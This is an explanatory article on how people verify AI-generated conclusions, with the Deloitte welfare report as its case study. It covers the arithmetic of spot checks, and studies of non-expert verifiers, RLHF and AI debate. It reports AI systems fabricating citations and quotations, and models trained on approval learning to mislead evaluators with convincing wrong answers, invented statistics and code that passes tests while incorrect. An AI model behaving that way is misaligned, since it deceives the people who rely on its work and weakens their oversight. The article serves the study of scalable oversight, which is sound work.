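# Human verification of AI-generated conclusions: the burden of checking, who is qualified to check, and speed against trust

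## What checking an AI-generated conclusion involves

Human verification of AI-generated conclusions is the work people do to check whether those conclusions are true. The conclusion may be a figure in a report, a case cited to a court, a mathematical theorem or the diagnosis of a software flaw. AI systems now produce all of these faster than people can check them. Courts, journals, software projects and governments therefore must decide how much checking they want, who should do it, and whether to wait for it.

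A conclusion usually combines several *claims*, the smallest parts that someone can check separately. The person who checks them is the *verifier*, and software that does the same job is an *automatic checker*. The *audit burden* is the time, skill and money that checking takes, whoever provides them. A *false acceptance* occurs when a verifier approves something that is wrong. Much of the worry concerns *hallucination*, the established word for false or invented content that an AI system presents as fact. Some computer scientists dislike the word because it suggests a mind that perceives things.

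### A source check on one sentence

A *source check* means finding out whether a cited source exists, says what is attributed to it, supports the claim, and is still current.

In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. One passage discussed *Amato v Commonwealth*, a court case about "robodebt", a scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income. According to a journalist's query, in emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law, the report quoted "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26, as holding that "the burden rests on the decision-maker to be satisfied on the evidence" before claiming a debt, and that entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based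 on an assumption unsupported by evidence". The report was AI-assisted rather than AI-written. Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. According to a letter in a second release from the department, Deloitte confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the report's errors.

That one sentence contains at least five claims: that there is a case called *Amato v Commonwealth*, that a judge named Davis decided it, that the court's text has paragraphs 25 and 26, that those paragraphs contain the quoted words, and that the words describe the law accurately.

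The Amato case is real. Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) announced that the Federal Court had made orders, agreed by both sides, that the government's decision to raise a debt against Deanna Amato was wrong. But in three places the report gave the case number as FCA 1019 of 2021, which belongs to an unrelated migration case. A verifier who typed that number into a legal database would have found a real judgment, and would have had to open it to see that it was the wrong one.

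The passage the report quoted does not appear in the orders, which have no paragraph 25 or 26, and the judge's name is Davies. Checking a direct quotation is quick if the text is open to read, because an exact-word search settles it. A paraphrase is harder to check. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) includes instructions for people who check sentences from AI research reports, which advise searching for paraphrases of a sentence's key terms because the writer may have reworded the source. A search that finds nothing therefore proves little, and somebody has to read the source.

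Whether the source supports the claim is harder to judge in this example, because the invented quotation is close in meaning to the real orders. The Canberra Times' *irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that Justice Davies found "no probative material before the decision-maker" for the assumption that Amato had earned her income evenly across 26 fortnights. An editor could delete the quotation, cite the orders and keep the point. But a lawyer would need to judge whether that is sound, because the orders resolved one woman's debt with the government's consent, while the quotation states a rule for everybody.

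Deloitte and the journalist disagreed openly about a second citation in the same report. Deloitte had cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support building the welfare system from modular parts. The journalist objected that Carney argues in the article against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic in nature", since flexible modules could help to treat people individually. A search engine cannot resolve this disagreement, because the verifier has to understand both the article and the recommendation.

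Checking whether a source is still current also takes judgement. After the complaints, the department went through the footnotes one by one. It found that the report cited a risk management policy from July 2014 which the government had updated in November 2022, and marked the footnote for review. It also found that newer months had been added to a web page of caseload figures since publication, and marked that footnote accurate. Both verdicts are defensible, because a figure for March 2025 stays correct when later months are added, whereas an old policy may no longer describe what officials must do.

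### What software can settle

Software is good at the first question and worse at each one after it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by AI systems, mostly from 2025. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. They then gave three models an 83-line program that tests addresses, and let the models correct their own citations. Confirmed dead links fell below 1 per cent, but the program could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. People still have to check these, though when the researchers opened 600 of them in a real browser, 89 per cent were live or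 merely blocked.

A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts attributed to it. For the leading commercial models of early 2026, more than 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of pages were relevant. The share of citations whose pages supported the attributed facts ranged from 39 to 77 per cent. An AI model judged both relevance and factual support. The researchers calibrated its fact-checking against 50 to 100 judgments that people had reviewed, and it counted uncertain cases as failures, so the 39 to 77 per cent range is an estimate and may be too low.

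The gap between factual support and the other two measures is still hard to dismiss, and it widened when the models could do more research. As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout, so a reader who only clicked on the links would not have noticed the decline.

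In a similar case in Canberra, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues" three days before the report's date. Nine were broken links and three were problems with page numbers. Six of the report's footnotes cited a book on the welfare state that does not exist, but they gave no web address, so a check for broken links would not have caught them.

### Why checking can cost more than writing

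A language model produces a false footnote as easily as a true one. To check the footnote, the verifier has to find the source, get access to it, read enough of it and understand how it bears on the claim. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) describes the same imbalance in science, where language models make it easier to produce text that looks like a research paper, but reviewers' time does not increase to match.

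Invented sources can take the most work to check, because a search for something that doesn't exist has no clear stopping point. The department's table lists the missing book as "unable to find" in one row and as non-existent in another. The supposed author settled the matter when she was asked about the book and confirmed that she had never written it.

Checking takes little effort when a conclusion can be tested directly. Anyone with a calculator can confirm a factorisation that took months to find, and a single counterexample, once found, can disprove a general claim. Mathematicians can also have a proof written in Lean, a programming language that automatically checks every step. People still have to check whether the theorem as written in Lean means what they intended.

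A low-cost check may not be decisive, so You and colleagues adjust a check's cost for how far its result settles the question. They divide the cost, *c*, by κ, a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures decisiveness, to get the effective cost, *c*/κ. A ten-minute check that is only half decisive therefore has an effective cost of twenty minutes. Experts may need months to check a major proof by hand, but their result settles the dispute, so κ is close to 1. A computer simulation may have a low *c* but a high effective cost if it leaves out the mechanism that matters.

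### Verification pressure

You and colleagues combine this cost with the number of claims and the capacity to check them:

*verification pressure* = (claims arriving in a period × effective cost of checking one claim) ÷ checking capacity in that period

At a pressure of 1 or below, verifiers can in principle check every claim. Above 1, the share they check is at most the inverse of the pressure. You et al. treat it as exactly the inverse, but real verifiers also lose time to interruptions and dead ends.

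Suppose an organisation receives 600 claims a day and each takes 10 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 6,000 minutes, but five verifiers with 300 minutes each can supply only 1,500. The pressure, which is the time needed divided by the time available, is 4. The verifiers check 150 claims, a quarter of the total, and leave 450 unchecked every day. To bring the pressure down to 1, the organisation would need twenty verifiers, a way to check each claim in two and a half minutes, or a quarter as many claims. If a better AI system doubled the number of claims instead, the pressure would rise to 8, and the same five verifiers, working as hard as before, would check only an eighth of the claims.

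The formula gives only an average. It assumes that verifiers check claims at random, but a sensible verifier starts with the claims that would do the most damage if wrong. How much the checked quarter shows about the rest depends on how the verifiers chose it. The formula also doesn't account for what happens to the other 450 claims. You and colleagues argue that peer reviewers short of time fall back on signals that are easy to see, such as benchmark scores, formal compliance and a technical appearance. Working links would be a similar signal in a consultant's report.

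### Who counts as a qualified verifier

Adding people raises checking capacity only if they can find an error and act on it. That takes knowledge, access to the sources, time, and the authority to reject the work. The Deloitte case shows how easily people can have some of these without the others.

Christopher Rudge, a law lecturer, contacted the Australian Financial Review after he realised that a Deloitte report used colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with their work, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*. Noticing this took knowledge of the field, since an outsider would have had little reason to question a plausible title from a real publisher. Rudge went to the newspaper because he had no power to send the report back.

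The department did have that power, but access was sometimes a problem. Beside one footnote, its checker wrote that they could not open the paper to test it. The timetable of 1 July also gave officials only until the close of business the next day for final comments on a report with 141 footnotes. At ten minutes a footnote, one verifier working 300 minutes a day would need nearly five days. Officials may have read earlier drafts, but a day and a half was not enough for one person to check the sources.

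A verifier with all four can still fail through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when contrary evidence is available. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite information that should have stopped them. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an official might see that a link checker reported no faults and look no further.

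Checking a result is also separate from being answerable for it, which means having to correct it, repay money or accept a penalty if it is wrong. Rudge checked without being answerable for anything, while Deloitte was answerable whether or not it had checked. On 22 August Deloitte assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist's query arrived about the Amato quotation, which was in the body of the report. In September the department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, and the firm delivered a revised report on 26 September, maintaining that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

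Checking AI-generated conclusions raises three questions: who bears the burden, who is able to check, and whether waiting would do more harm than an error. In the Canberra case, the department had paid for assured work, but an academic, a journalist and the department's own staff did much of the checking. A source check before delivery might have delayed the report by about a week. The correction took twelve weeks and left the department worried about the credibility of the recommendations, so waiting would have done less harm. Waiting may do more harm when the unchecked conclusion warns of a software flaw that attackers could already be using.

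## How much a passed spot check proves about a long report

Verifiers under too much pressure often do a *spot check*, in which they check only a sample of a document's claims. If every claim in the sample is true, someone still has to decide whether to trust the unchecked ones. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate that a passed spot check should make a reader very little more confident in a long document with only a few errors.

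### The model

A document contains *n* claims. It is either reliable, meaning that all are true, or unreliable, meaning that *f* of them are false or unsupported. Before any checking, the reader puts the probability that it is reliable at *p*. The verifier picks *b* different claims at random and judges each one correctly. The document passes if all *b* are true.

A reliable document always passes. An unreliable one passes only if the verifier misses every false claim. On the first pick, *n* − *f* of the *n* claims are true, so the chance of picking a true one is (*n* − *f*)/*n*. If that happens, *n* − 1 claims remain, of which *n* − *f* − 1 are true, and so on. Multiplying the *b* fractions gives *q*, the chance that an unreliable document passes:

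*q* = (*n* − *f*)/*n* × (*n* − *f* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *f* − *b* + 1)/(*n* − *b* + 1)

The documents that pass are therefore a mixture. Reliable ones contribute a share *p* of all documents, and unreliable ones that slip through contribute (1 − *p*) × *q*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that a document which passed is reliable:

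*value of a pass* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Suppose a document has 40 claims, two of which would be false if it were unreliable. The verifier carefully checks five, and the reader starts at even odds. The probability *q* that an unreliable document passes is 38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36, or about 0.76. A pass therefore raises the reader's confidence that the document is reliable from 50 per cent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76), or about 57 per cent. Out of 1,000 such documents, all 500 reliable ones would pass, and so would about 381 of the 500 unreliable ones. A failure would be far more informative, because a single false claim shows that the document is unreliable.

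An official who checked ten of the Deloitte report's 141 footnotes at random would have had a 64 per cent chance of missing all six that cited the non-existent book.

### Why long documents with few errors are the hard case

The next table applies the formula to documents of different lengths, assuming two false claims in each unreliable document and even starting odds that a document is reliable. The last column gives the number of checks needed to raise the value of a pass to 0.8.

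| Claims in the document | Share covered by five checks | Chance that an unreliable document passes | Value of a pass | Checks needed for a value of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 10 |
| 40 | 12.5% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 20 |
| 80 | 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 40 |

A document with false claims passes a spot check only if all of them lie in the unchecked part. If a document contains two false claims and the verifier checks half of it, each false claim has about a one in two chance of going unchecked, so the document passes about a quarter of the time. If the verifier checks only five claims out of 80, each false claim has about a 94 per cent chance of going unchecked, so the document passes about 88 per cent of the time (0.94 × 0.94).

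Adding true claims can help a bad document pass a spot check. A ten-claim summary with two errors has a 0.22 chance of passing a five-claim check. Appending 70 accurate statements about the background raises that chance to 0.88, even though both errors remain. A system that writes at length has the same effect, whether or not anyone intends it. Bańka and Chudziak suggest either increasing the number of checks in line with the number of claims or limiting the length of the AI system's output.

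They tested the formula on documents assembled from FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims labeled by whether text and tables support them. Reliable documents contained only supported claims, while unreliable ones also contained one, two or five claims that the evidence contradicted or could not settle. For each combination of document length, number of errors and number of checks, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents and ran 20 random spot checks on each document, using the labels in place of a perfect verifier.

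When each unreliable document contained two false claims and five claims were checked per document, increasing the length from 10 to 80 claims raised the share of unreliable documents that passed from 22.0 to 88.0 per cent. The share of passed documents that were reliable fell from 82.0 to 53.2 per cent. The overall pass rate rose from 61 to 94 per cent, so a manager who watched only that rate might have concluded that quality was improving. FEVER, an older collection that uses only text as evidence, gave almost identical figures.

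These experiments confirm the arithmetic but add little else. Because the labels were always right and the samples were random, the content of the claims could not affect the result, and drawing coloured balls from an urn would have produced the same numbers.

The fewer false claims an unreliable document contains, the more checks a verifier needs. For a pass on an 80-claim document to reach a value of 0.8, the verifier needs 19 checks if an unreliable document contains five false claims, 40 if it contains two, and 60 if it contains one. When Bańka and Chudziak instead assumed that errors grow with length, at one false claim in five, the value of a pass from five checks fell only from 0.819 to 0.761 as documents grew from 10 to 80 claims.

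As AI systems improve and make fewer errors, *p* should rise, but the bad documents they still produce become harder to catch. Suppose 95 per cent of a system's 80-claim documents are perfect and the others contain one false claim each. Checking five claims and finding no errors raises the reader's confidence that a document is perfect from 95 to 95.3 per cent, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the system's record.

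Somebody has to establish that record by checking whole documents. In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) uses a standard statistical rule to calculate how many documents to check. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than a share *x* of documents are bad, an organisation needs to check roughly 3/*x* of them in a row without finding a bad one. For a limit of 5 per cent, that means about 60 documents of the same kind, each checked in full.

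### Where real reports differ

Bańka and Chudziak chose their values for *n*, *f* and *p* rather than measuring them in real AI-written reports. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) supply realistic values in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. They had four AI systems write 1,440 short investment memos from the official filings of 30 companies, then used an automatic checker to compare 77,272 claims with those filings. The filings contradicted between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent of the claims, depending on the system. But the average memo contained 48 to 63 claims, so between 37 and 41 per cent of memos had at least one contradicted claim. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they checked.

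These figures suggest a *p* of about 0.6 and an *n* of about 50. The affected memos contained 1.4 to 3.0 contradicted claims on average. Five clean checks would raise a reader's confidence in a memo from 60 to 65 per cent if a bad memo contains two false claims, and to 62.5 per cent if it contains one.

The errors also came in clusters. If they had occurred independently, about two-thirds of the memos by Codex, an OpenAI agent running GPT-5.5, would have contained at least one. Only 37 per cent did, because the affected memos had three each on average. Clustering helps the verifier, since there are fewer bad documents and the worst of them are easier to catch. The bad memos that pass a spot check tend to be those with a single error.

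The model also weights every error equally, although a wrong page number may not matter and a wrong total may invalidate the argument. Claims can also depend on one another. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, give an invented example in which an AI research report states that a new method scored 58.1 on a test and the older method 52.3, for a gain of 5.8. Both scores match the records, but they come from different versions of the test data, so the comparison is invalid. A verifier whose sample included both scores would pass them and might never check whether they were comparable.

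Finally, verifiers make mistakes. If they sometimes approve false claims, more bad documents pass, and a pass is even weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### When a pass is good enough

Whether 57 per cent is enough depends on the stakes. Let *V* be the gain from accepting a reliable document and *L* the loss from accepting an unreliable one. The expected result of accepting is the value of a pass times *V*, minus the remaining probability times *L*. That is zero or better when

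*value of a pass* ≥ *L*/(*V* + *L*)

The threshold is 0.8 if the loss is four times the gain, and 0.9 if it is nine times the gain. The 40-claim document in the example qualifies only if the loss is at most about 1.3 times the gain. A check that is sufficient for a short document can also be insufficient for a longer one. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold is 0.67, so five clean checks justify accepting a ten-claim document but not a 20-claim one.

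This rule leaves out any harm done by rejecting a document. The threshold should be lower when withholding the document does harm, as it might with a warning about a software flaw.

### Choosing what to check

Few verifiers choose claims at random if they can avoid it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that AI research reports can contain hundreds of claims and that an expert can take hours to check a single hard one. They therefore gave their experts 40 claims from each report, chosen for importance and risk.

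Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on what this kind of selection can achieve. A verifier first screens *K* items cheaply, perhaps by letting software score each one, and then inspects *B* of them with care. With random selection, the share of inspections that find something worth finding is just the base rate. In a spot check, that is the share of claims that are false. With screening, the share is at most

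base rate + 0.59 × √(*J* × *K*/*B*)

Here *J* is the amount of information, in bits, that the screening score gives about which items are worth inspecting. If the score gives none, *J* is zero and the verifier does no better than chance. Even a weak score can help a great deal if there are many items to choose from, but because of the square root, screening four times as many can at most double the improvement.

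How close a verifier gets to that limit depends on the highest scores, because the verifier inspects only the top few items. If the scores follow a bell curve, going from 10 screened items per inspection to 100 raises the average score of the inspected items by about half. Going to 1,000 raises it by only another quarter. Screening works much better when a few items score far above the rest, as a citation to a book that no library holds would. Within a single report, the verifier also can't screen more claims than the report contains.

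Researchers have measured useful but modest improvements. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a system that flags factual errors in peer reviewers' comments on scientific papers. In the reviews of language-processing papers that they studied, 4.8 per cent of comments contained an error, and the comments the system ranked most suspicious contained errors two to three times as often as comments picked at random. A person who read the three most suspicious comments on each paper would have found an error in 40 per cent of the cases where the reviews contained one, and nothing wrong in the other 60 per cent.

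Lijo saw a similar advantage when an AI reviewer checked 25 short financial briefs that each contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up only one line of the companies' accounts for each brief. It chose a line that exposed the error in eight briefs (32 per cent), compared with 15 per cent for a random choice, though the sample was small.

In the spot-check model, tripling the hit rate has about the same effect as tripling the number of checks. For the 80-claim document with two false claims, it would raise the value of a pass after five checks from 0.53 to 0.60. Reaching 0.8 would still take about 14 checks, or more if the screen became less accurate further down its list.

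A second opinion from another AI system can also help screen claims for errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used one AI model to check another's answers to questions about heart disease. A doctor then reviewed 100 of the claims that the checker had accepted, without knowing the checker's verdicts. The doctor found that 27.3 per cent of the claims disputed by a second AI judge were wrong, compared with 2.2 per cent of randomly chosen claims. These rates rest on a handful of errors, but the gap is large. The first checker's warnings were right more often, but only about half the time, so someone had to separate the real hallucinations from the false alarms.

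Scores can also fail where verifiers need them most. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested scores based on a model's uncertainty about its own output. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, got 71 per cent of programming problems wrong in the quarter that took the most resources to verify. Within that quarter, its uncertainty had no statistically significant relation to which answers were wrong.

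Lei You's analysis assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen. Qian and Ge point out that reviewers can be misled even if nobody intends it, because the system under review also produces the citations, explanations and logs they use to decide where to look. If developers train a system to satisfy those reviewers, its reports may start to look easier to check without becoming more accurate.

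Screening also changes what a pass means, because the formula for *q* holds only for random samples. After a targeted check, the reader needs to know how often the screen misses a false claim, and someone has to check claims it rated as safe to find out. A verifier with time for ten checks might use seven on the most suspicious claims and three on a random draw from the rest. Three random checks reveal almost nothing about one document, but 100 documents would provide 300. If all 300 were clean and errors were independent, the rule Lijo uses would put the error rate among unflagged claims below about 1 per cent. At that limit, roughly half of all 80-claim documents would still contain an error.

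## Experiments with verifiers who know less than the AI

The arithmetic of spot checks assumes that a verifier judges every claim correctly. But people often know less about the subject than the AI system does and could not have reached its conclusions themselves. To measure how well such people verify, researchers choose questions to which the researchers already know the answers, give the verifiers some kind of help, and count the correct judgments. The average over all questions can mislead, because someone who agreed with everything an accurate AI system wrote would score well and catch none of its mistakes. A better measure is how often people judge correctly when the AI is wrong.

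### Explanations and evidence

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 online workers and asked each to judge 20 claims as true or false, with no time limit. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were true. Workers who saw only the claims were right 59 per cent of the time. A second group also read ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had picked, and reached 73 per cent. A third group read a short explanation by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and reached 74 per cent. Workers took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the passages.

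The explanation seems to give the same accuracy in less than half the time. But ChatGPT's own verdict was right on only 78 per cent of the claims, and the results change when those claims are analysed separately from the ones it got wrong.

| What the workers saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
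| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Workers who read a wrong explanation did worse than workers who had only the claim, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When asked for their reasons, many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

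Suppose ChatGPT judges 100 claims and gets 22 wrong. At the rates in the table, people who read its explanations would overrule it on about 8 of the 22 wrong judgments and about 10 of the 78 right ones, so they would add more errors than they removed. People who read only the passages, without seeing ChatGPT's verdict, would disagree with it on about 12 of the wrong judgments and 16 of the right ones. Replacing ChatGPT's verdicts with theirs would also add more errors than it removed, but their disagreements would help identify claims to recheck. Those 28 claims would include about 12 of the 22 errors, compared with about six in 28 claims chosen at random.

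Si and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to show people two ChatGPT explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. This reduced over-reliance, but accuracy fell where the single explanation had been right, because ChatGPT could also write a convincing explanation for the wrong side. For example, when given the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, ChatGPT wrote a supporting explanation that placed him third and an opposing one that placed him fifth, both citing Wikipedia. The second remedy was to show the passages along with the explanation. This took the longest (2.7 minutes per claim) and was not significantly better than showing the passages alone.

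Workers who did catch a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a New York cemetery. Readers can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes, but they don't have that clue when a wrong explanation is consistent.

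Later experiments with better models found similar results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave people checking facts different kinds of AI assistance. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to over-rely on it, while showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions about factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer of unaided participants was right 49.9 per cent of the time. For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers then showed participants its two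 most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On 122 such questions, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, and by a statistically non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

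Xu and colleagues also had the model break each question into about nine parts, answer the parts it was sure of, and leave the others to a person. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual searches. Accuracy fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions and did not change on detecting deception. These differences were each measured on a few dozen questions at most, but the deception result has an obvious explanation. The model had divided up what the suspicious conversations were about, such as gardening advice, so none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The same explanation would apply to any system that decides which parts of its work a person sees.

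People could also add little, since the model was wrong and the participants were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Asking a person on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, but using confidence to decide when to ask raised it by only 0.4 points, which the experiment could not distinguish from zero. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

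Better presentation can raise a verifier's confidence without raising accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With the usual long log of steps, participants missed small errors that mattered. Participants who used a new display designed by the researchers felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. If an organisation had asked its staff whether the new display helped, they would probably have said yes.

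### Training on human approval

Many developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model until its answers score well. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards whatever raters approve of, which can include wrong answers that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question to judge a model's answers about a long passage they could consult. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from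 the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

On the reading questions, false acceptance rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent after training on ratings collected for that task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent after training on general ratings from a public website where users compare chatbots. On the programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The models' answers barely became more correct. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the rise.

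Training made the wrong answers harder to spot. Before training, the reading model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which readers noticed. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and sometimes cited invented statistics. Incorrect programs generated before training typically failed the first test a student wrote, while some generated after training passed all the student's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, which led the students to rely more on tests.

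Researchers dispute how much of this comes from approval training itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original conclusion. They do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Another weakness is that the programming experiment used no human ratings in training. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for what a hurried person would check.

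The bugs affect the explanation for the misleading answers more than the measurements of the people who read them. Readers who were paid to be right approved about two-thirds of one model's wrong answers. But the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. After a model was trained for approval, more than 80 per cent of its responses earned the top satisfaction rating, and in a marketplace scenario it used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. That experiment counted misleading language but did not measure whether anyone believed it.

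### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, on the theory that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

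The best-known early success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Its judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read, while two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that had the full text debated the answers. The researchers recruited 30 people, trained them and kept the best 21. Including practice, the judges made 6,476 judgments in over a thousand hours, an average of at least nine minutes each. Unaided, people chose the right one of two answers 60 per cent of the time.

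Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used real factual disputes in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Their 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The judges could ask questions, and a session took about 11 minutes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a later and larger experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 non-experts and had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argue about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

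| Experiment | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | from 61.4% to 60.0% | from 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | from 51.3% to 48.8% | from 41.3% to 57.6% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in each experiment, but its final accuracy varied widely. In the first experiment, it made judges almost as accurate as people who had read the stories, who score about 89 per cent on such questions. In the most recent one, judges improved significantly but reached only 57.6 per cent, when guessing between the two answers would give 50 per cent. Judging from the percentages, that condition had about 92 judges, too few to rule out that they were guessing by the end.

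The single adviser did harm because people followed it when it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong advisers, and combining them shows that judges ended up correct in 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. Those figures are very close to the 87 and 35 per cent for people who read a ChatGPT explanation. The COVID-19 judges had roughly ten times as long and could question the adviser, but this seems to have hardly protected them. Judges with mainstream views who started and stayed wrong also became more confident, by about 20 points with a single adviser and 10 with a debate.

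#### Why verified quotations matter

A judge who cannot read the story cannot tell a real scene from an invented one. Khan and colleagues therefore had the debaters mark their quotations, and a program compared each one with the text and labelled exact matches as verified for the judge. The researchers told judges to trust only the verified quotations.

The label lets the judge see at once whether the quoted words appear in the story, which is the easiest part of a source check, but not whether they represent the story fairly. A single adviser can quote accurately and still leave out the sentence that matters, and judges' most common mistake with single advisers was failing to get the key quotations from them. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing sentence. When judges of debates went wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, mostly by choosing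 poor quotations.

The researchers also tested the quotations separately, using AI models as judges. Removing the quotations lowered the judges' accuracy, while removing only the arguments raised it, so the arguments were helping the wrong side. This fits the results on Wikipedia claims, where a persuasive explanation harmed accuracy more than the passages it drew on.

Different access to evidence may explain some of the decline from 88 to 58 per cent. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources to cite. The 2026 experiment had no text that only the debaters could see and quote, so the judge had to decide mainly between two confident accounts. Carro and colleagues note that earlier experiments without such a text had also given inconsistent results. But the judges differed too, since Khan and colleagues had selected and trained theirs over several weeks.

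#### Persuasion, voting and time

If training on approval teaches a model to persuade, debate might make that skill useful. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the one that a second model preferred. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. The result is encouraging, but selecting among arguments is a weaker form of optimization than training a model to win. Carro and colleagues describe later work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge also learned to exploit it.

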